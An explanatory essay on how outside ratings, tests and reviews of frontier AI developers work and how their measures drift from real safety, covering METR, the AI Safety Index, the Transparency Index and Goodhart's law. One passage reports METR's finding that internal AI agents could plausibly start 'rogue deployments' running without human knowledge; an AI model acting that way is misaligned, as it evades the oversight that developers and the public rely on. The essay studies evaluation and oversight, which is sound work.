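# How reliable outside evaluations of AI developers are when their measures drift from real safety

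## Who evaluates AI developers from outside, and what they can observe

In third-party evaluation of AI developers, outside bodies rate, test or review companies that build AI systems. They focus mostly on a few frontier companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because their general-purpose systems are the most capable and could do the most damage. Criminals might use such a system for cyberattacks, the system might act in ways that nobody intended, or thieves might copy it. The likelihood of these outcomes depends partly on the model and partly on the company's testing, access controls and monitoring, little of which outsiders can observe directly.

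Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and found that most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. They use "assessment" as a general term that includes verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing a system or organisation). They reserve "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination of a company's records, technology and claims. They thought that full auditing of frontier developers, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. Since then, a few evaluators have gained deeper access, mostly at Anthropic, so much of the public record concerns that one company.

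### Four kinds of evaluation

A company rating is a grade or score for a whole developer. Raters read what the company has published, especially its safety policies and system cards (documents in which a developer reports tests and safeguards for a model it releases), and usually send it a questionnaire. They score the company on a list of indicators and combine the scores. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, both work this way. Raters don't need a developer's permission, so they can grade one that refuses to talk to them and compare it with its competitors, but they observe only what developers put in writing.

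Testers give a model tasks, most often through the interface that paying customers use, and score what it does. They measure what the model can do or, increasingly, what it tends to do, such as deceive. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models since 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports of such tests, twelve done in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, done with no company involvement. Each test covers one model, in one set-up, on one date, and does not show whether anyone at the company reads the alerts when that model misbehaves.

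Some developers also write risk reports, in which they argue, with evidence, how much risk their models pose. A reviewer reads the report, ideally unredacted, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and other materials, then summarized and assessed the company's case. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is doing similar work on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

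The material that reviewers can read varies a good deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the company's report can find flaws in its argument but has hardly any way to discover an incident that the company left out.

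In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems and records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, intended to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR will publish its risk assessments, subject to redactions. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, has begun a more limited collaboration with Anthropic.

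Evaluators often combine these methods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR drew as well on a simulated attack that an embedded tester had carried out at Anthropic. It concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing released models, because it depends partly on how well the companies monitor their own agents.

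### Target, proxy and drift

An evaluator wants to know how likely a developer's systems and practices are to cause serious harm. This likelihood is the target of the evaluation, and it cannot be measured directly. Many of the harms have never happened, and Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Evaluators therefore measure a proxy, something observable that stands in for the target, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a published policy, or an answer to a questionnaire.

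An evaluator's findings can depend heavily on the choice of proxy. For example, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research matters for safety because faster growth in capability leaves less time to find and fix dangers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives two figures from METR's work at the company. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Both figures could be right, because a person's output and a model's rate of improvement are different quantities. But an evaluator who used the staff poll to measure acceleration would report a number about six times as large as one who used the benchmarks.

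A proxy drifts when it starts out informative but its link to its target weakens over time. For example, if only two developers in an industry have written a safety policy, an observer may reasonably take the policy as a sign that those two care more about safety than the others. If every developer has one five years later because customers ask for it, having a policy no longer distinguishes them. One common cause of drift is described by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it.

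### From a company's practice to a reader's decision

Information about what happens inside a developer passes through several steps before a reader acts on it, and some of it can be lost at each step. Anthropic's account of its research speed-up is a useful example because outsiders have seen both the public and private versions.

Anthropic uses its models to help build the next ones. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) describes a threshold the company has set itself, the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

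A company has to measure the speed-up before it can disclose its size, and that measurement may be inaccurate. In its February report, Anthropic relied in part on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

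Readers of public reports can observe less than reviewers with private access. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading measures implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording agreed with the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

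Suppose a company rating includes the indicator "Does the developer publish an assessment of its models against its own thresholds?" A rater who finds the assessment in the public report awards the full mark. A developer with an estimated speed-up of 1.1 would earn the same mark as one at 1.97, because the indicator records whether an assessment exists but not its content.

The evaluator then combines the indicators into a grade. If there are twenty indicators of equal weight, this one makes up 5 per cent of the total. If two firms match on everything else, one with full marks on this indicator and none on protecting its models from theft gets the same grade as one with the opposite scores, and someone who sees only the final letter cannot tell them apart.

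Finally, a reader uses the grade to make a decision, perhaps a hospital manager choosing a product or a fund buying shares. The manager wants to know whether one product is safe for patients, but the raters did not assess that. The grade can also become outdated. The August report covered models as they stood in mid-July, and by October Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

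Evaluators with closer access rely less on what a developer publishes, but the developer can still limit what they disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and made staff available for interviews. It then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but left METR free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. In such a case, the evaluator knows far more than any rater could but can't share much of the evidence with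 the public.

### Reliability and validity

In everyday English, a reliable evaluation is one that people can trust. Specialists in measurement use "reliable" more narrowly, to mean that repeating a measurement gives the same result. They call a measure valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

A score can be perfectly reliable and still be worthless as a measure of whether safety warnings reach the people in charge. Suppose two raters check whether each of ten companies has published a policy that protects staff who report safety concerns. All ten have one, and the raters, working separately, agree on every company and agree again a month later. But in five of the companies, managers quietly punish anyone who uses the policy. The raters give these five the same mark as the five where staff can speak up, and a third rater would do the same.

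Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement, treats a score as a stable part plus random error. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. The correlation between the score and any other quantity, including what the score is meant to measure, cannot exceed the square root of that share. For example, a reliability of 0.49 caps the correlation at 0.7. Even when reliability is 1, the correlation may be zero.

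The two properties call for different checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It assigns outside assessors three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means examining work the developer has already done. One form of confirmation, replication, checks reliability. Assessors rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. They may find errors in how the developer ran the test, or a model whose answers shift with small changes of wording.

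Another form of confirmation, methodology review, concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A reviewer might ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or general knowledge of microbiology, and whether "capture the flag" hacking exercises measure real offensive skill or a knack for puzzles. Rerunning the tests would not answer these questions, but a reviewer who reads only the design will miss faults that appear when the test runs. A holistic review follows the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, which is close to what METR does with risk reports.

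In robustness assessments, outside assessors use their own methods, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would, to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which the Forum acknowledges has less to do with evaluating safety claims. A report that outside experts took part in testing a model may therefore mean that they checked the company's claims, or only that they helped with the work. System cards do not always make clear which, and Brundage and colleagues found that some mention outside evaluators only in general terms. The Forum's scheme covers assessments that developers themselves arrange, so it does not include company ratings.

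### Who relies on the result

Few businesses or public agencies can examine a frontier model themselves, so a shared outside assessment saves each of them from having to try. If the grade is too high, they deploy the system where it can do harm. They may also face a negligence claim because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the standard of care for deploying such systems is unsettled. Insurers need the same information to price their policies, and some exclude AI-related harm altogether because they lack it. If the grade is too high, insurers charge too little and don't find out until customers file claims.

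Investors had a pressing reason to read METR's November findings because Anthropic planned to list its shares later that month, in what could be the largest initial offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Regulators and legislators are in a weaker position, since they must decide where to look and what to require while most details about the risks still come from the companies. They may conclude from a flattering evaluation that a problem needs no rule.

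Journalists and commentators report results to everyone else in shortened form. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez gives the range, but under a heading that makes a different claim, "AI is now building AI twice as fast".

A developer's staff use outside findings when they argue about whether a model is ready. Safety teams can come under pressure to sign off early, and an undeserved good grade gives the people pressing them evidence to cite. A grade that is too low also does damage. Careful developers spend more on safety than careless ones that make similar claims, and if evaluators cannot tell them apart, the careful firm gains no customers from the extra spending. Experience in other industries suggests that a failure can also hurt companies that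 were not at fault. Brundage and colleagues recall that after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread to producers across the sector and lasted for years.

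## How documents and questionnaires become a company's grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful company rating to examine because the Institute publishes the evidence its reviewers read as well as the grades. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The July 2026 edition, its fourth, covers nine companies. Five are American-owned (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is French (Mistral). No company scored above a C+, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

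### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Institute's staff chose the companies mainly from a public leaderboard of model capability as it stood on 11 April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. They then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators): how the company and outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities.
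- Current Harms (nine): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (four): the document in which a company sets out which dangers it will look for and how it will respond.
- Existential Safety (four): preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (four): company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
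- Information Sharing (ten): disclosures, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect later incidents. Most of the evidence came from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. To fill gaps in the public record, the Institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the other four did not.

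The staff sorted this material into grading sheets, with a row for each indicator and a column for each company. A typical row covers bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. It records that Anthropic runs a private programme and pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. xAI's programme excludes problems with how its models behave, and staff found no public programme at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. A company's column can mix several models. xAI's cites Grok 4.1 on risk testing, Grok 4.2 on protection against tampering and Grok 4.3 on benchmarks.

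Seven AI researchers and governance experts received the sheets, and each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. For each domain, a reviewer read the evidence, decided which parts mattered most and gave every company one letter grade rather than a score for each indicator. The Institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Risk Assessment grade mainly on outside testing and another mainly on the company's own tests.

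The sheets describe what each letter means, but reviewers still have to interpret the descriptions. In Risk Assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art testing, independent review and no potential for serious harm. A C means partial testing, little outside input and serious harms that are mostly under control. Each description covers both how well a company tests and how well it controls harm. If a company tests very well and its tests show that it controls a serious harm poorly, it fits none of the descriptions, and reviewers have to decide whether to grade it on its testing or on its control of the harm.

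The Institute then turned the letters into points, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' points in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. Because the domains count equally, an indicator in a small domain can matter far more than one in a large domain. If reviewers weigh all the indicators within a domain equally, the three on whistleblowing, which sit in a domain of four, make up 12.5 per cent of the overall score, while any seven of the ten in Information Sharing make up 11.7 per cent.

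### What the letters hide

Anthropic's letter grades in July were B+ for Information Sharing, B for Governance, B− for both Current Harms and Safety Frameworks, C+ for Risk Assessment and D+ for Existential Safety. In points, these are 3.3, 3.0, 2.7, 2.7, 2.3 and 1.3, which average 2.55. The Institute published an overall score of 2.66 because it averaged the exact domain scores, which it publishes only as rounded letters. The last column below repeats the calculation from the published letters for all nine companies, so its figures are not the Institute's.

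| Company | Published score | Published letter | Average of the six domain letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 |

All nine of these averages are below the published score, which suggests that the Institute rounds down, giving a company the highest letter whose threshold it has reached. If it rounded to the nearest letter, some of the averages would probably be above the published score. Rounding to the nearest letter would also raise Anthropic's 2.66 from a C+ to a B− (2.7) and xAI's 0.65 from an F to a D− (0.7).

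Rounding also hides differences between companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have a C+ for Risk Assessment, although the Future of Life Institute names OpenAI the leader in that domain. Using letter grades instead of exact scores also reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba.

A small change in a score can look like a real decline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+. In the next edition, in July, OpenAI scored 2.28, and the results table shows a C with a downward arrow, though the text beside it still gives the grade as C+. If five reviewers grade a domain and one lowers OpenAI from C+ to C, the domain score falls by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, so three such changes would account for the whole drop.

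Between the two editions, two reviewers also left the panel, one joined it, and the Institute added indicators on incidents and on military use. The arrow is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI became less safe between December and July. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to explain by a few reviewers' choices, but part of it may have come from the questionnaire.

### Claims that nobody checks

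The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. If a system card describes a test that the company ran badly or did not finish, the description goes into the grading sheet and the reviewers grade it as if it were accurate. Investigative journalists and whistleblowers sometimes correct the record, but only when someone discloses the problem.

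The Institute also admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. In some places it has had to replace the question it cared about with one it could answer. It would like to know how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, but they rarely publish this, so the Index looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose. A company could thoroughly study whether its model can break into other people's computers and still leave its own computers poorly defended.

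Each reviewer has to decide how to interpret missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that a company treats its critics well, that its staff are too frightened to complain, or that few journalists cover it.

Answering the survey can change this evidence, and it also counts directly as one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Meta did not answer in December but did in July. Its overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, the only gain among the eight companies in both editions, and its Information Sharing grade rose from D− to D+. xAI answered in December but not in July, and its Information Sharing grade fell from C to D. Other things had also changed at both companies. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework,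 and reviewers criticized xAI over reports that its chatbot had generated child sexual abuse material. Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of answering the survey from these other changes, but a rater should want to know that effect before treating the two editions as a trend.

The Institute also acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that the reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. The grade's reliability, in the technical sense of how closely reviewers agree, is therefore unknown. The Institute calls the companies' stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what they do.

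### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a research and governance nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that companies have published. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI examines how a company looks for risks, whether it has turned its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger a response, what safeguards it commits to, and who in the company is responsible for the risks and who oversees them.

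The narrow scope makes a rating like this easier to check. Anyone who doubts SaferAI's judgment of a threshold can see whether the framework gives a number. But a framework is a set of promises, and readers cannot judge from its quality whether the company keeps them or will stand by them next year. Reviewers for the July Index complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development when their models approached danger thresholds.

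The Institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI for the Index's Safety Frameworks domain, and its reviewers assigned the grades. If SaferAI overlooked a clause in a company's framework, SaferAI's own rating and the Institute's grade could both contain the same mistake. Close agreement between the two would therefore be poor evidence that either is right.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

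The Foundation Model Transparency Index replaces reviewers' discretion with a checklist. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or none. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to make the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

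The checklist measures what a company discloses, so a developer could reveal everything about a dangerous model and score 100. A company can also earn a point without giving the public the fact in question. If it trained its model on rented hardware and doesn't know how much energy this used, it earns the point by saying so and naming the supplier. If a contract forbids the disclosure, the company generally earns the point by explaining that.

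Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports themselves from public sources, using an AI agent to search for material they had missed. Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. The average company had about 31 points at this stage, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57 per cent of the time. By this rough calculation, which is not in the paper, the scorers got about three quarters of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. That is a good result. The Future of Life Institute publishes no comparable figure.

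The companies then saw their scores and could respond. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of its final value. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the process. The exchange produces some real disclosure, since the final reports are public, but a company with staff to spare for it can outscore an equally open competitor that has none to spare.

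The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this fall as a decline in transparency, but they also rebuilt the checklist between 2024 and 2025. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. They made another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and the other 55 were new.

Some of the indicators were deliberately harder in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, a company earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized in the later stages of training. A company that published the same description in both years could lose the point without becoming less open.

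The average score fell by a little over 17 points, and at least eight of those points must come from indicators that the researchers revised or replaced for the new checklist. The nine unchanged indicators are worth at most one point each, so they can account for no more than nine points of the fall. Some of the other eight may still reflect greater secrecy, but the totals do not show how many.

The average fell partly because Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were included for the first time and all three scored below it. Six companies that appeared in both years also scored lower than before, with drops ranging from two points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral.

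Particular disclosures give better evidence that companies changed their conduct. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Fewer companies than before described the stages of their models' training, a topic on which the checklist had hardly changed. The number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 to seven.

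The drop in company reports is a change in conduct that also affects the measurement. The researchers required reports in 2024, and companies preparing them made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. When Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports in 2025, they became less cooperative, and the researchers also lost a source of points. The evidence supports the claim that some companies now disclose less than they did, but the 17-point fall does not show how much less. Measuring that would require scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 checklist.

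### Whether the ratings agree

If two ratings measure related things, companies that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Seven companies appear in both the December 2025 Safety Index and the 2025 Transparency Index. The table below shows their Safety Index scores, which come from the Future of Life Institute, and their Transparency Index ranks, which follow the order in which Wan and colleagues list the companies.

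| Company | Safety Index score | Safety Index rank | Transparency Index rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 2.08 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation ranges from −1, when two orders are exact opposites, to 1, when they are identical. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. Here S is 16 and n is 7, so the correlation is 0.71. Neither group of raters publishes this figure.

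Seven companies are too few to show much. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still occur about 9 per cent of the time. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.95, so the data fit almost anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

The two ratings agree only in placing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other four companies. Among those four, the correlation between the ratings is −0.4, but their Safety Index scores are within 0.19 points of each other, so their order means little. The three companies rated most transparent, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not in the Safety Index, so nobody can compare the two ratings for them.

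Even a high correlation would not prove the ratings were accurate, because both groups of raters rely heavily on what companies publish, and the same system card could mislead both.

Researchers have studied disagreement between raters much more closely in finance, where investors buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between pairs of them. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and separated three sources of disagreement. Differences in measurement, or how agencies assess the same quality, accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement. Differences in scope, or which qualities agencies include, accounted for 38 per cent, and differences in weight, or how much each quality counts towards the total,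 accounted for 6 per cent.

All three sources can affect AI ratings. The Transparency Index and the Safety Index, for example, differ in scope. The Transparency Index has nine indicators on the computing power, energy and water used to train a model, which the Safety Index leaves out, but it does not score performance on safety benchmarks, as the Safety Index does.

The Future of Life Institute's grades and the Transparency Index cover different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement about xAI. In December, the Institute gave xAI a C for Information Sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind. On the Transparency Index, xAI scored 14 and Google 41. The Institute's Information Sharing grade gives credit for joining voluntary schemes, publicly acknowledging extreme risks and answering the survey, which xAI had done. Many of the points on the Transparency Index are for disclosing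 details of training data, computing power and use, and xAI disclosed almost nothing about these.

Both ratings cover bug bounties, for example, but measure them differently. Wan and colleagues gave the point to OpenAI but not to Anthropic, because Anthropic had not disclosed key terms of its programme. The Safety Index's reviewers see a description of each programme, including its gaps, and can give Anthropic partial credit for having one.

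Weighting seems to matter less here too, at least within the Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally. If the published July letter grades are instead weighted by the number of indicators in each domain, Anthropic's average rises from 2.55 to 2.68, but all nine companies stay in the same order. This calculation can't test the weights within each domain, which each reviewer chooses and does not report.

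Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. The Safety Index could have the same problem. Its reviewers know which company they are grading, and a reviewer who grades several domains may let an impression from one influence the grades in another. Comparing each reviewer's grades across domains could help detect this, but only the Institute has those grades.

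## Why a measure stops tracking what it stands for

Ratings can change the behaviour of the companies they cover, and some raters want them to. The Future of Life Institute publishes its Index partly to create reputational pressure on companies to raise their standards. On its website, the Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". A company can respond by becoming safer or by doing things that raise its score without making it safer, and someone who sees only the new score cannot tell which it did.

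Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant sort into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

### A score as safety plus everything else

We model a company's score as P = T + G, where T is the company's true safety (higher means safer) and G is everything else that affects the score, such as clear writing, a generous reviewer or staff who know what raters look for. We assume that T and G are independent.

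The variance of P, a measure of how widely scores spread, is then var(T) + var(G), and the covariance of P with T is var(T). Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of P and T gives the correlation between score and safety:

corr(P, T) = √( var(T) / (var(T) + var(G)) )

If T and G are also normally distributed, a company that scores d points above average has an expected safety that is d × var(T) / (var(T) + var(G)) points above average.

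Suppose var(T) is 1 and var(G) is 0.25. Then some companies hire people to work on the score while others ignore it, and var(G) rises to 3.

| | Before companies work on the score | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of G | 0.25 | 3 |
| Correlation between score and safety | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Expected safety of a company 2 points above average on P | 1.6 above average | 0.5 above average |
| Chance that the higher-scoring of two companies is the safer one | 85% | 67% |

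The ranking becomes less informative when some companies put more effort into presentation than others. If every company gained one point through better presentation, var(G) would not change and the ranking would be as informative as before. But the average score would rise by a point, and anyone comparing it with last year's could wrongly conclude that the industry had become safer.

An evaluator can't detect the problem from the scores alone. In this example, the variance of the scores rises from 1.25 to 4. It would rise by the same amount if var(G) stayed at 0.25 and companies had grown further apart in safety, with var(T) at 3.75. The correlation between the score and T would then be 0.97, making the score a better measure of safety than before. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs evidence about T that doesn't come from the score.

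The model assumes that T and G are unrelated and normally distributed, and both assumptions can fail. If the least safe companies work hardest on their scores, T and G are negatively related. If G also varies more than T and the relationship is strong enough, companies with high scores will tend to be less safe than companies with low scores. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if extreme values are much more common in G than in T, score and target can be negatively correlated among the highest scores. A few companies that spent enormous sums on presentation could have this effect.

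### The four variants

Regressional Goodhart already occurs in the model, because picking the company with the highest score selects partly for safety and partly for a high G. With nine companies and var(G) at 3, the top score is on average about 3 points above the mean, but the company that earned it is only about 0.7 points safer than average. The safest of the nine would be about 1.5 points safer than average.

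This happens even if no company knows that the rating exists, so *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post, questions whether this variant belongs under Goodhart's law. It is also the easiest variant to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' theorem, which in this model means multiplying the company's lead by 0.8 or 0.25, as in the table. But the evaluator has to know var(G). An evaluator who kept using 0.8 after companies began to work on the score would overestimate a leading company's safety margin more than threefold.

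In extremal Goodhart, the score reaches a range where its old relationship with the target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their design limit. Suppose AI developers have so far reported between five and 20 safety tests per model, and those with more tests have had larger safety teams. A company that reports 400 tests, most of them generated automatically, is far outside that range, and a rater has no grounds for thinking its team is 20 times as large as that of a company reporting 20 tests.

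Causal Goodhart results from the evaluator's own intervention. In its summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, so a rater might have taken publication as a sign of unusual openness to criticism. The Institute now advises Alibaba and Z.ai to adopt and publicize such a policy. If it also sent out a template and every company posted a copy, publication would reflect the Institute's persuasiveness instead of a company's openness.

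Adversarial Goodhart involves someone, usually the company, whose goals differ from the evaluator's. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly invented story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a rating gave points for every safety flaw a company found and fixed, staff could plant easy flaws in a test version and then report finding and fixing them.

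Real cases are harder to classify. The Institute reports that Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars people from criticizing the company. The policy is a poor guide to how Meta treats critics, whether or not anyone at Meta wrote it with ratings in mind.

An evaluator who can't tell which variant is occurring may choose the wrong remedy. Discounting high scores corrects for random error but does little when a company has studied how it will be scored. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming, which conflicts with publishing every indicator in advance.

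### Time taken from unmeasured work

A company can become less safe while its score rises, even if everything it does to raise the score is useful and honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how this happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They used the example of paying teachers according to pupils' test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

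In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and they choose how to divide their effort between measured and unmeasured tasks. In one version, how tiring the work is depends only on the total time spent. Any bonus for measured work, however small, then leads workers to spend all their time on it, because an hour of unmeasured work is just as tiring and earns nothing extra. If the unmeasured work is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even when the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

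A safety team with 100 hours a week might spend 40 on tests and reports that raters read and 60 investigating alerts from the company's internal monitoring, which raters cannot observe. If managers start judging the team by the company's grade, the team gains by moving 20 hours from alerts to reports. The reports improve and the grade goes up, but the team spends a third less time on alerts.

An evaluator's choice of questions can influence how a developer divides its time. Nearly half of the Future of Life Institute's company survey is about whistleblowing, but only three of its questions are about how the company uses AI systems internally. The number of questions on a topic doesn't determine their weight in the grade, but a team preparing its answers will probably spend more time on whistleblowing than on internal use.

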